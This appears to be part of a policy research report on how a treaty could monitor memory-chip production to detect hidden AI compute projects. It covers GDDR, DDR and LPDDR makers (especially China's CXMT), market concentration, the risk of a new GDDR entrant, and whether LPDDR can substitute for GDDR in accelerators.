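Inspectors might be able to check part of Wuxi's output without entering China. The 1a process uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. American export restrictions keep the necessary machines out of China, so SK hynix does this step in South Korea and the rest in Wuxi. At full capacity, Wuxi would have to send roughly 162,000 to 171,000 wafers a month to South Korea. Inspectors there could count them and look at the masks in the EUV machines, which would probably reveal the type of memory. They would miss any wafers made without EUV on Wuxi's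 older production lines, and GDDR6 may not need EUV.

### Brokers and doubtful makers

Some lists of GDDR suppliers have more than three names. MarketPublishers' *Global Graphics DDR SDRAM (GDDR SDRAM) Market Research Report 2024* adds the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond and China's CXMT to the usual three as "key companies". The page is an advertisement that covers every generation from GDDR2 to GDDR6 without matching companies to generations, so a firm could be on the list because it once sold GDDR3. The trade reports on GDDR7 name only the usual three. Shilov (2024), in *SK hynix*, for instance, expected all three to produce it and mentioned no others.

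The advertisement is too vague to establish a fourth maker of GDDR6, but it is a reason to check both firms' catalogues before basing a treaty on there being only three. It also shows that the number of makers depends on which generations the treaty covers. Older graphics memory is slower, and stock from former makers may remain.

Brokers also sell GDDR. Fusion Worldwide's *K4VAF325ZC-SC28* lists 50,000 of Samsung's 2 GB GDDR7 chips. If the broker has them all, that is 100,000 GB, or 78 times the memory that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows in an undeclared cluster. The chips carry Samsung's part number, so the listing does not add a maker, but monitors could not track these chips through Samsung's sales records alone.

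A seller could also print a new name on the package. Manufacturers usually solder GDDR chips onto the card, so there is no equivalent of the branded modules that dozens of firms assemble from other companies' DDR chips. If inspectors suspected relabelling, they could open a chip and look at the die. TechInsights does this commercially, and its reports cover the die's markings, circuit layout and manufacturing process.

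As of early October 2026, it is very likely that only three firms make GDDR7. The same is probably true of GDDR6, although the evidence is thinner, and nobody seems to have established it for older generations. All the evidence comes from product pages, trade news and chips that someone bought and opened, so it would not reveal a fab that made GDDR only for its own government.

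## LPDDR and DDR: more makers, one of them in China

At least eight firms make DDR memory, while only three make GDDR7. Public evidence confirms only four makers of the newest products, DDR5 and LPDDR5X: the three large makers and CXMT, a Chinese firm with about 9% of the world's DRAM sales. CXMT's importance to a treaty monitor depends less on its size than on whether China admits inspectors.

### Makers by generation

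The fullest list of firms that sell older DDR is in *行業概覽* ("Industry Overview"), a chapter of a chip designer's draft prospectus for a share sale in Hong Kong. The designer paid the consultancy Frost & Sullivan 520,000 yuan for the market data, which cover DDR4 chips of up to 8 gigabits and all earlier generations. The data rank twelve sellers for 2025. Six only design chips and pay other firms to make them, while the other six have their own fabs. The chapter replaces company names with letters, but the founding years and headquarters it lists suggest that the six with fabs are Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, Nanya and Winbond of Taiwan, and Fujian Jinhua of China.

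Two more firms with fabs, CXMT and PSMC, belong on the list. CXMT launched an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip in 2019, although the chapter leaves it out. PSMC of Taiwan makes consumer DRAM under its own name and manufactures DRAM for other firms, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

| Maker | Home | DDR4 or older | DDR5 and LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | Yes, but cutting back | Yes |
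| SK hynix | South Korea | Yes, but cutting back | Yes |
| Micron | United States | Yes, but cutting back | Yes |
| CXMT | China | Yes | Yes |
| Nanya | Taiwan | Yes | Unclear |
| Winbond | Taiwan | Yes | Unclear |
| PSMC | Taiwan | Yes, partly for other firms | No evidence |
| Fujian Jinhua | China | Yes | No evidence |

The four entries in the last column are based on two comparisons. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate the cost of DDR5 at all four firms. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* compares CXMT's LPDDR5X with the best mobile memory from the other three. Nanya and Winbond concentrate on mature manufacturing processes but may still make some DDR5, especially Nanya, the larger of the two.

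There is less evidence that the list of makers is also longer for LPDDR4. CXMT sells LPDDR4X to phone makers such as Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo. Winbond also sells mobile memory, but the Hong Kong prospectus does not specify which generation.

The six designers without fabs add brands but no production sites. An inspector would find their dies at the fabs that make them, but a buyer would see only the designer's name on the chip, so sales records would have to link each designer's chips to the fab that made them.

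The three large makers are leaving this part of the market. Their combined share fell from about 70% in 2024 to 65.8% in 2025, according to *行業概覽*, which forecasts that Taiwanese and mainland Chinese firms will fill the gap. The company that commissioned the forecast hopes to be one of those firms, so it has an interest in the result. But 聯合新聞網's *集邦：本季DRAM合約價看增 南亞科、華邦、力積電等市占同步向上*, a Taiwanese news report, also reports that the large makers are cutting DDR4 while Nanya, Winbond and PSMC gain share. The number of older-memory makers that matter to a monitor will therefore probably grow.

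YMTC, China's other big memory company, does not appear to make DRAM in volume. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) describes it as a producer of NAND flash, which keeps data without power, and ranks it third in the world in NAND shipments.

DRAM sales figures leave little room for another large producer. TrendForce put worldwide DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CXMT's reported sales of $17.8 billion and TrendForce's figures for Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC add up to about 99.5% of that. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because such estimates can be wrong by more than half a percentage point and might omit memory that a firm made for its own government.

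### What CXMT makes

Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur, and the city government of Hefei launched CXMT in 2016. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) reports that the company followed its 2019 DDR4 chip with mass production of DDR5 in 2024 and LPDDR5X in 2025. According to Yicai, LPDDR brought in 66% of CXMT's revenue in 2025 and DDR 32%. That leaves at most 2% for everything else, including HBM and any GDDR.

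CXMT announced LPDDR6 production on 29 August 2026 and its fifth-generation manufacturing process on 20 September. At the end of October, the company said the new process had been in mass production since September and yielded at least 50% more dies per wafer than the previous one, according to Global Times' *CXMT’s nine-month revenue surges over 700%* (2026). It also said engineering samples of chips from a sixth-generation process had passed verification. CXMT did not say how many chips it was making on the fifth-generation process.

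Wang and colleagues were more cautious in June. They expected most of CXMT's 2026 output to come from its fourth-generation process, which they consider equivalent to the large makers' 1z. They compare the fifth generation to 1a. They suspect that the share of CXMT's dies that pass testing is below the 85 to 90% normal for a mature 1z line, and they estimate that its DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its three rivals' DDR5. Their estimates don't contradict the September announcement, since a process that entered mass production so late in the year could hardly have supplied much of the year's output.

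Customers' purchases are some evidence of the chips' quality. A supply-chain source told Yicai that more than 30% of non-Huawei Android phones sold in China contained CXMT's LPDDR. A person in Shenzhen's AI server industry said their company used to buy from Micron and had bought much more from CXMT in 2026. Both sources are anonymous, and CXMT did not reply to Yicai's questions about its share of the phone market. Still, phone makers would be unlikely to put unreliable memory in so many phones.

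If the claim about the fifth-generation process is right, a production line that switched to it would make 50% more dies from the same number of wafers, so inspectors could not rely on wafer counts from earlier years.

CXMT entered the market despite high costs. It had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025, its first profitable year, but Hefei's state investors kept funding it. Chinese state bodies own well over 30% of the company. In 2016 it would not have counted as a likely entrant under the 1997 US merger guidelines.

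### CXMT's share by revenue, bits and wafers

CXMT says in the prospectus it filed in December 2025, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）*, that it has the largest DRAM capacity in China and the fourth largest in the world. Outside estimates give the same ranking, but CXMT's share depends on the measure. The revenue shares below are from the research firm Counterpoint. The lower figure for 2028 is Morgan Stanley's, as reported by The Korea Times, and the other figures are from Wang and colleagues.

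| Measure | Date | CXMT's share of world DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | 5% |
| Revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 9% |
| Bits shipped | 2025 | 9% |
| Bits shipped | 2027, forecast | 12% |
| Wafer capacity | 2025 | 11 or 13% |
| Wafer capacity | 2028, forecast | 15 or 17% |

Wang and colleagues give both figures for 2025 wafer capacity without explaining the difference. They expect CXMT's capacity to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, with SK hynix at 595,000 and Samsung at 720,000.

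In 2025 CXMT shipped about 9% of the world's DRAM bits but had about 5% of the four largest makers' combined DRAM revenue, because its rivals sell more server memory and HBM, which cost more per gigabyte. Its share of wafers is larger than its share of bits, probably because its older process fits less memory on each wafer and more of its dies fail.

A hidden AI project needs gigabytes, so the share of bits is the most useful of the three measures to a monitor. Revenue share can even move in the opposite direction from output. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to shrink when its Korean rivals begin to supply expensive HBM4. CXMT could be making more memory than ever when that happens.

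These figures cover all types of DRAM. No public source seems to give CXMT's share of LPDDR or DDR5 alone, but that share must be higher than its share of all DRAM. According to the Hong Kong prospectus, HBM and similar stacked memory accounted for 22% of DRAM revenue in 2025. CXMT sold almost none of it, so its share of the remaining revenue was more than a quarter higher than its share of all DRAM revenue.

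Published market shares are also revised after publication. In August, *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share* (Shaik, 2026) reported Counterpoint's first estimate of CXMT's share for the second quarter of 2026, which was 7%. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) now gives 10% for the same quarter. Treaty inspectors who allocated their effort by the first figure would have underestimated CXMT's share by almost a third.

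### The concentration index for all DRAM

Lapedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, gives Counterpoint's original estimates for the third quarter of 2025. SK hynix had 34% of revenue, Samsung 33%, Micron 26%, CXMT 5% and Nanya 2%. The HHI was therefore

34² + 33² + 26² + 5² + 2² = 1,156 + 1,089 + 676 + 25 + 4 = 2,950

A year later, Samsung had 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and CXMT 9%:

38² + 29² + 21² + 9² = 1,444 + 841 + 441 + 81 = 2,807

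Smaller firms held the remaining 3% and could add at most 9 points, so the index was about 2,810. Counterpoint has since revised its 2025 figures, which lowers the earlier index to about 2,880. About half of the apparent 140-point fall comes from the revision.

Both results are far above the American threshold of 1,800. They are below 3,333, the lowest score possible with only three firms, so GDDR7, which has three makers, must be more concentrated than DRAM as a whole, whatever those makers' shares. But the index fell by at most 5% over the year, even though the share of the one large maker based in China nearly doubled, which is the change that matters most to a monitor.

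Shares for each firm are published only for older DDR. *行業概覽* gives Samsung 29.9%, SK hynix 20.6%, Micron 15.3%, Nanya 10.4%, Winbond 8.6%, and the other seven firms between 1.0% and 2.2% each. These shares give a concentration index of about 1,755, just below the official threshold. The index counts the six designers as separate suppliers, although several may use the same fab, and it leaves out CXMT, so the true concentration of production could be somewhat higher or lower.

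### If China stays outside the treaty

All of CXMT's output would be outside share, and a hidden project in China could buy from CXMT without any inspector seeing the sale. *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. At that price, CXMT's sales of $17.8 billion correspond to 9.4 billion gigabits, or nearly 1.2 billion GB.

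DRAM makers together produce about 13 billion GB a quarter, and 100,000 H100s hold 8 million GB. CXMT, with 9% of the market, could make that much in about 15 hours, and probably less, because its prices are somewhat below the average. Even makers with a combined 0.06% of the market could supply a project of that size within a quarter if they sold it everything they made. A treaty therefore could not leave CXMT unmonitored, even if it were concerned only with very large projects.

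CXMT's memory would be harder to get for a hidden project outside China. Only 3% of the company's revenue in 2025 came from outside mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Yicai. Customs officers in treaty countries could look for these shipments. But if the same share of its memory went abroad in the third quarter of 2026, that was about 35 million GB, more than four times the memory of 100,000 H100s. Traders in Hong Kong could have sent more abroad.

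SK hynix has 29% of world revenue and makes roughly 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi, so counting Wuxi could add up to 12 percentage points to the outside share, bringing it to about 21%. The true addition is probably smaller, because Wuxi makes general-purpose memory and SK hynix earns much of its revenue from HBM.

Wafer capacity may be a better guide. CXMT's expected 350,000 wafers a month and Wuxi's 180,000 to 190,000 make up about 26% of the four largest makers' capacity. The share is probably higher for LPDDR and DDR alone, since neither CXMT nor Wuxi makes much HBM. Inspectors in South Korea could still count most of Wuxi's wafers but none of CXMT's.

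If China stayed out of a treaty, a large part of LPDDR and DDR production would be closed to monitors, but they could still inspect nearly all GDDR production by visiting plants in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. CXMT earns almost nothing from products other than LPDDR and DDR, and Wuxi probably makes little or no graphics memory.

### If China joins

The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that China is a member. Inspectors would then have four large makers to visit instead of three, and they could also visit Wuxi.

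CXMT would add considerably to inspectors' work. It has production lines in Hefei and Beijing and is preparing a site in Shanghai, where production should increase during 2027. Wang and colleagues think the Shanghai site alone could eventually process over 400,000 wafers a month, more than the whole company can process today. Inspectors would also have to visit Fujian Jinhua to cover older DDR.

They would need access to CXMT's production lines as well as its accounts. Chinese state bodies own a large part of the company, so the government whose compliance the treaty has to verify could influence the company's reports. Small gaps in those reports would matter, because dividing CXMT's estimated output by its capacity gives 1,100 to 1,500 GB per wafer, which is about as much memory as the draft would allow in an undeclared cluster.

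CXMT used 95.73% of its capacity in 2025, according to the figures that 王 took from the prospectus. Its capacity at the end of that year was about 265,000 wafers a month, so the unused part came to about 11,000 wafers a month. At the output per wafer just estimated, a month of that unused capacity could provide the memory for 100,000 H100s. An inspector would therefore have to check that machines reported as idle were not running.

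The table compares the effect of China's membership with the effect of CXMT's existence. It uses Counterpoint's revenue shares for the third quarter of 2026 and assumes that every other government admits inspectors. In the two cases without CXMT, its sales are divided among the remaining firms in proportion to their own. The higher outside shares count SK hynix's Wuxi plant as 40% of the company's revenue, which is probably too much.

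| Case | Large makers | HHI | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT exists, China joins | 4 | 2,810 | Close to 0% |
| CXMT exists, China stays out | 4 | 2,810 | 9%, or 21% with Wuxi |
| No CXMT, China joins | 3 | 3,290 | Close to 0% |
| No CXMT, China stays out | 3 | 3,290 | Close to 0%, or 13% with Wuxi |

If China joins the treaty, having CXMT as a fourth large maker means more inspections but barely changes the share of DRAM outside the treaty. If China stays out, CXMT raises that share by 8 or 9 percentage points. China's decision whether to join can change the share by up to 21 points, but it doesn't affect the concentration index. Even without CXMT, a treaty that excluded China could leave more DRAM unmonitored than one that included China and had four large makers to inspect.

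Taiwan matters in a similar way, especially for older DDR. Its firms sold 25.1% of that memory in 2025, compared with 9.2% for mainland firms, though the mainland figure omits CXMT. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC had only about 3% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but at Counterpoint's average price, even PSMC's own-brand sales of $200 million correspond to 13 million GB. Their older chips hold 1 GB or less each, so a builder would need at least 80 of them to match the memory capacity of one H100. If Taiwan kept inspectors out, they would also lose access to Micron's fabs there and might miss some GDDR production.

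If inspectors have access to both China and Taiwan, GDDR is easier to monitor than DDR5 and LPDDR5X only because it has one fewer large maker, and so fewer fabs to inspect. This advantage would be much greater if China joined the treaty and later withdrew. Monitors would then be unable to track more than a billion gigabytes of LPDDR and DDR a quarter, but their ability to track GDDR would hardly change as long as none was made in Wuxi and no Chinese firm had started making it.

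## Whether a fourth firm could start making GDDR

CXMT could probably bring a GDDR6 chip into production within about two years if its owners wanted one, though GDDR7 would take longer. The company has little commercial reason to try while ordinary memory is scarce and expensive, but a government could give it other reasons. The assumption that no new maker will appear soon or unnoticed therefore depends more on incentives than on technology.

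### How the field shrank to three

Graphics memory had more makers in the 2000s. One of them, Infineon's German subsidiary Qimonda, shipped its first GDDR5 samples in late 2007 and filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. AP reported that Qimonda blamed a steep fall in DRAM prices and difficulty raising money. Both problems affected its whole DRAM business.

Two other firms entered the market by buying or licensing technology that Qimonda left behind. Elpida, then Japan's leading DRAM maker, announced on 6 August 2009 that it would acquire licences and part of Qimonda's GDDR design work, according to Digitimes. It also employed former Qimonda engineers at a new design centre in Munich. Six days later Winbond (2009) announced that it had licensed Qimonda's patents, know-how and software for graphics memory. In November Winbond agreed to make GDDR3 and GDDR5 in Taiwan for Elpida to sell under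 the Elpida name.

Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and Micron bought it the following year, so its plants stayed in the industry under another name. Qimonda and Elpida both failed as DRAM makers in general, so their failures are poor evidence that GDDR is too difficult for smaller firms. It is unclear when or why Winbond gave up graphics memory.

The small size of the market better explains why nobody replaced them. CXMT's written reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange cites figures from the research firm Yole, which put GDDR at 3% of DRAM shipments in 2024 and DDR and LPDDR together at 92%. The DRAM market was worth $97.6 billion that year, so GDDR would have brought in about $3 billion at the average price per gigabyte, or $6 billion at twice that price. Omdia's earlier forecast of 15% would imply nearly $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Yole's figure.

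A new DRAM fab costs more than $10 billion, according to CXMT's prospectus, so nobody is likely to build one for GDDR alone. A firm that already makes DRAM can instead use some of its existing wafer capacity. The realistic entrants are therefore CXMT and the smaller makers of older memory. Nanya, the largest of those, was still developing DDR5 in mid-2025, according to the same prospectus, so it is unlikely to move into GDDR7 early. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC are also in Taiwan, where inspectors would already need access to Micron's fabs. CXMT is the strongest candidate and the one monitors have most reason to worry about.

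### What an existing DRAM maker would need

The hard part of making a GDDR die is the circuitry that moves data on and off it, which has to run much faster than in DDR. CXMT is approaching the necessary speeds. Its DDR5 reaches 8 Gb/s per pin and its LPDDR5X reaches 10.7 Gb/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's banned memory maker CXMT unveils surprising new chipmaking capabilities*. TrendForce reports a peak of 12.8 Gb/s for CXMT's LPDDR6.

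Micron's slowest GDDR6 runs at 14 Gb/s per pin, only 9% faster than CXMT's LPDDR6 at its peak. GDDR7 is a bigger step because, even with three-level signalling, a pin at 28 Gb/s has to send about 18.7 billion signals per second, 46% more than CXMT's LPDDR6 at its peak, and the extra voltage level makes each signal harder to read. Pin speeds understate the step, even for GDDR6, because phone memory usually sits right next to the processor or on top of it, while GDDR sends its signals across a circuit board.

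CXMT's manufacturing process is probably not an obstacle. Samsung makes its 2 GB GDDR7 chip on 1z, and Wang and colleagues consider CXMT's fourth-generation process equivalent to 1z. But "1z" mainly describes the size of the storage cells, so the transistors that drive CXMT's pins could still be slower than Samsung's.

A GDDR maker also has to test its chips at full speed. Elpida's design centre in Munich was not fully operational until the company opened a laboratory there for this testing, according to Evertiq's *Elpida opens Munich High Speed DRAM Test Laboratory*. The leading suppliers of such test equipment are Japanese and American. CXMT acknowledges in its prospectus that political tensions limit its access to some foreign supplies, so it might have trouble buying testers that are fast enough for GDDR7.

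A customer then has to approve the chip. According to CXMT's prospectus, engineers usually design the die, make a trial batch and test it against JEDEC's standard. Customers then test samples in their own products before the company decides on mass production. CXMT can rely on phone makers to test LPDDR, but for GDDR it would need a firm whose processors have a GDDR memory controller, and China has few such firms.

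### How long entry takes

The table shows how long some comparable projects took. The DDR5 row instead shows how far CXMT was behind its rivals, because the date it began development is not public.

| Product | Starting point | Time to samples | Time to volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elpida's GDDR5 | Purchase of Qimonda's designs, August 2009 | 4 months, planned | 8 to 11 months, planned |
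| CXMT's LPDDR6 | Publication of the standard, July 2025 | 8 months, rumoured | 13 months |
| CXMT's DDR5 | Volume production by the three large makers, 2021 | Unknown | About 3 years |
| CXMT's DDR4 | Founding of the company, 2016 | Unknown | About 3 years |

Elpida's chip is the only GDDR product in the table. It was the firm's first, a one-gigabit part that ran at 6 Gb/s per pin, according to pcsemicon's *Elpida completes development of 1-Gigabit GDDR5* (2009). DV Hardware's *Elpida makes its first 1Gb GDDR5 memory chips* (2009) reports that development took only three months because Elpida had Qimonda's designs and help from Winbond's engineers. A firm without those advantages would need longer. The production dates are Elpida's plans and may have slipped. Elpida's two-gigabit chip, which it intended to make in its own Hiroshima fab, was due in the second half of 2010, about a year or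 more after the purchase.

The LPDDR6 dates come from Tencent Tech's *全球首发，雷军点赞！长鑫官宣LPDDR6内存量产* (2026). LPDDR6 probably took more work than these dates suggest, because firms that help write a standard can start designing before it is published, and CXMT had already made earlier generations of LPDDR. CXMT was slower with DDR5, where it lagged by three years, according to a TechInsights text reposted on SemiWiki.

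A reasonable guess is that CXMT would need one to two years to start making GDDR6 and two to three to start making GDDR7, though no documented case matches its position closely. JEDEC published the GDDR7 standard in March 2024. If CXMT had started work then and moved as fast as it did with LPDDR6, it would have been making GDDR7 by the spring of 2025. It was not, either because GDDR7 was harder or, more likely, because CXMT had other priorities.

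### What CXMT inherited and what it discloses

CXMT also built its business on Qimonda's technology, but this probably gives it at most a small head start in graphics memory. According to Wang and colleagues, Polaris Innovations, a Canadian-owned patent company, bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications from Infineon in 2015 for roughly €30 million. Polaris licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders have said they also obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. CXMT later hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda.

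The most important technology CXMT inherited from Qimonda was the buried wordline, a control line sunk into the silicon to make each storage cell smaller, which is useful in every type of DRAM. But Qimonda's administrator sold GDDR designs to Elpida and Winbond ten years before CXMT signed its licence. Any copies in CXMT's documents would describe chips from 2009 or earlier. CXMT's LPDDR6 is already twice as fast per pin as the GDDR5 that Elpida developed from those designs.

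CXMT does not appear to sell any GDDR. Its prospectus lists GDDR as a type of DRAM but names only DDR and LPDDR as the company's own product lines. Its reply to the stock exchange compares its range with those of the three large makers and lists GDDR only for them. In that reply, CXMT concedes that it offers fewer types of memory and says it is exploring new ones, without naming them. Trade news up to early October 2026 doesn't seem to mention a CXMT GDDR chip either.

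These documents are good evidence that CXMT earned no significant revenue from GDDR up to mid-2025, but much weaker evidence that it had no GDDR project. The comparison in the reply also omits HBM from CXMT's range, yet Wang and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 of the company's 265,000 wafers a month were going to HBM by the end of 2025. At CXMT's estimated output of 1,100 to 1,500 GB per wafer, a GDDR line using 5,000 wafers a month could take five to six weeks to make as much memory as 100,000 H100s hold. It might take somewhat longer because GDDR's fast input and output circuits leave less room for storage on each die.

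CXMT could also make GDDR without adding it to its product range. Its prospectus lists contract manufacturing among the other products and services that together brought in 2.4% of its main business revenue in the first half of 2025. A Chinese chip designer could order GDDR dies from CXMT, much as Elpida ordered them from Winbond, and sell them under its own name.

### Chinese demand and CXMT's profits

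Chinese graphics-chip designers are the natural customers for a Chinese GDDR maker, and they have more reason than most companies to want a secure supply of memory. Moore Threads, for example, sells cards with GDDR6, which it has to buy from foreign firms as long as nobody in mainland China makes it. CXMT said in its reply to the exchange that Chinese companies increasingly prefer domestic memory makers for this security.

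Their orders would probably be small, though nobody seems to have published a figure. China accounts for about a quarter of the world's DRAM market by value. If GDDR makes up 3% of that market, as it does of worldwide shipments, all the GDDR bought in China comes to less than 0.8% of the world's DRAM, or about a twelfth of what CXMT shipped in 2025. Much of that GDDR presumably goes into cards with processors from NVIDIA or AMD, which choose their own memory suppliers.

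CXMT would also have to give up other sales. Its gross margin reached almost 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tencent Tech. Prices for LPDDR5X rose by about 80% in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *CXMT is nearing LPDDR6 production*. GDDR6 has become more expensive too, but a 1 GB chip still cost only $8.40 in September, while Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per GB. CXMT's prices were 5 to 10% below its rivals' early in the year. If these figures are comparable, CXMT would bring in roughly 40% less revenue from every gigabyte it switched to GDDR6, though GDDR7 might pay better.

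In its reply to the exchange, CXMT says it is concentrating on servers, phones, PCs and cars, and does not mention graphics cards. By the end of 2024 it had stopped making DDR4 under its own name.

CXMT has so much state ownership that profit may not decide whether it makes GDDR. Wang and colleagues expect government influence to help raise its HBM capacity from about 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, although ordinary DRAM currently has higher margins. Officials could also press it to make GDDR. For now HBM appears to be the priority, and GDDR would compete with it for wafers and engineers. But if CXMT's HBM turned out badly, GDDR, which doesn't need stacking, would be an obvious second choice for the government.

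The three existing makers could also create an opening for a fourth. Yicai attributes part of CXMT's recent growth to the large makers shifting factory space and research to server memory. If they neglected graphics memory in the same way, a shortage could make GDDR attractive even to a firm that cared only about profit.

### Whether monitoring would encourage a new maker

A treaty that monitored only GDDR would give some governments a new reason to want a fourth maker. Inspectors would see what Chinese graphics companies ordered from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, but not what they ordered from CXMT until the treaty covered its GDDR too.

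Existing proposals rely on a threat to halt chip production where monitoring fails. That threat would be a stronger motive to develop another GDDR supplier, because a country that imported all its GDDR could lose its supply in a dispute it had not caused. Monitoring without the threat would probably have less effect, because buyers could still get all the GDDR they wanted.

Negotiators could remove much of the incentive by opening every DRAM fab to inspection, whatever type of memory it made. CXMT would then gain no privacy by adding GDDR, and inspectors would already be in its plants if it did. But this would also remove much of GDDR's advantage for monitoring, because inspectors would have to check that CXMT was not making GDDR as well as monitor the three large firms that already make it.

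### What outsiders would see first

Outsiders had about five months' warning before CXMT announced volume production of LPDDR6. According to Tencent Tech, reports were circulating in March 2026 that the company had sent out samples. On 1 August, four weeks before the announcement, a person close to CXMT said that testing was nearly complete. HotHardware's *China's CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production Ahead Of Samsung & SK Hynix* reported that CXMT named its first customer in the announcement: Xiaomi, whose 18 Fold phone was due in September.

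CXMT began mass production of DDR5 in 2024 but did not publicly present its DDR5 range until 23 November 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s CXMT Takes Aim at Global Leaders With High-End DDR5 Memory Chips* (2025). TechInsights had found the memory in a Gloway-brand module by the start of 2025, as it reported in *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*. That was months before CXMT's presentation, but after production had begun.

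The first solid evidence of a new GDDR maker would probably come from someone buying a Chinese graphics card and taking it apart. News of samples might leak earlier, but only a few Chinese firms could test the samples, and a government could ask those firms to keep quiet. Official registers would help little, because chip layouts can be registered under names that do not reveal the type of memory. CXMT's prospectus lists four registered layouts under code names such as "dbpla". One of the four has been in commercial use since April 2023. If CXMT made GDDR only for government computers, none of it would be sold in shops, and there might be no public sign of it.

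Five months would be little time to amend a treaty, agree on access to the new maker's plants and send inspectors. Inspectors who already had access to the fab could find out sooner. Elpida planned to ship samples four to six months before volume production, and any maker has to produce masks and trial wafers before it can ship samples. Inspectors with the right to examine new masks at every DRAM fab might therefore have six months to a year to respond.

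## Whether AI chips could use LPDDR or DDR instead of GDDR

Monitoring the three GDDR makers achieves little if chip builders can use another memory type, even if a fourth maker never appears. Builders can do this for inference (running a trained model), as Intel and Qualcomm have both announced AI accelerators that use LPDDR. Finished graphics processors can't switch to another memory type, so they still depend to some extent on GDDR's makers. It is less clear whether LPDDR accelerators could train large models, since nobody seems to sell them for that purpose.

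### How many data lines each type needs

To calculate bandwidth, multiply the number of data lines by the speed of each line, then divide by eight to convert bits to bytes. A GDDR7 chip has 32 lines. At 28 Gb/s, the speed that NVIDIA uses in its RTX 5090, the chip delivers

32 × 28 / 8 = 112 GB/s

The LPDDR6 in Xiaomi's 18 Fold, a phone from 2026, has 96 lines. HotHardware gives their speed as 10.667 Gb/s and explains that 32 of every 288 bits are metadata, so only eight ninths of the traffic is useful:

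96 × 10.667 / 8 × 8/9 ≈ 114 GB/s

The phone's memory is therefore about as fast as one GDDR7 chip but needs three times as many lines. A DDR5 module with 64 lines at 8 Gb/s reaches only 64 GB/s.

The last two columns of the table show what it would take to match the bandwidth of a graphics card with 512 data lines, each running at 28 Gb/s. That bandwidth is 1,792 GB/s, or about 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s).

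| Memory | Data lines | Speed per line | Bandwidth | Units to match the card | Data lines to match the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip | 32 | 28 Gb/s | 112 GB/s | 16 | 512 |
| LPDDR6, as in Xiaomi's phone | 96 | 10.7 Gb/s | 114 GB/s | 16 | 1,536 |
| LPDDR6 at 14.4 Gb/s | 96 | 14.4 Gb/s | 154 GB/s | 12 | 1,152 |
| DDR5 module | 64 | 8 Gb/s | 64 GB/s | 28 | 1,792 |

The table assumes LPDDR6 packages with 96 lines, so a builder using packages with fewer lines would need more of them. Faster LPDDR6 narrows the gap, but GDDR7 is also getting faster. Samsung's fastest announced GDDR7 chip, at 42.5 Gb/s, moves 5.3 GB/s over each line, while LPDDR6 at 14.4 Gb/s moves 1.6 GB/s. GDDR will likely continue to move about three times as much data per line.

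LPDDR is the realistic alternative to GDDR. DDR5 is a poor substitute because no practical accelerator card has room for the 28 plug-in modules it would need, and those modules would draw far more power than LPDDR.

GDDR and LPDDR are both far slower than HBM. NVIDIA quietly lowered the rated bandwidth of each Rubin processor, which uses HBM, from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). The lower figure is still nearly eleven times the bandwidth of the 512-line GDDR7 card, a much bigger gap than between GDDR and LPDDR.

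### What the extra lines cost

Each data line needs its own circuit to send and receive signals, and designers usually put these circuits along the edges of the processor. Edge space is limited, so extra memory lines leave less room for links to other processors or require a bigger chip.

Intel accepted this trade-off in an accelerator first called Crescent Island and now sold as the GPU D-Series. The first model, the D270, uses LPDDR5X and reaches 1.5 TB/s, about 84% of the GDDR7 card's bandwidth. *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (Killian, 2026) reports that the D270 apparently has 1,280 data lines, which would be two and a half times as many as the GDDR7 card has. Memory connections seem to occupy three of the chip's four sides in Intel's diagram, according to HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X*.

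Intel's bandwidth figure is more than twice the 684 GB/s estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026), which was based on leaks that suggested 640 data lines. An inspector who knew only that an accelerator used LPDDR could therefore badly underestimate its memory bandwidth.

The extra packages take up some board space, but not a prohibitive amount. Leaked photographs of Intel's board show places for 20 memory packages, 12 around the processor and 8 on the back (Tom's Hardware, *Intel leans on LPDDR5X to dodge global HBM crisis*). The GDDR7 card needs 16 chips.

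One of LPDDR's attractions is its low power use. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), Intel's presentation of the design, lists low-power memory among the design's features and gives a figure of 350 watts for the whole air-cooled card. That figure includes the processor, so it doesn't show how much power Intel saved by avoiding GDDR.

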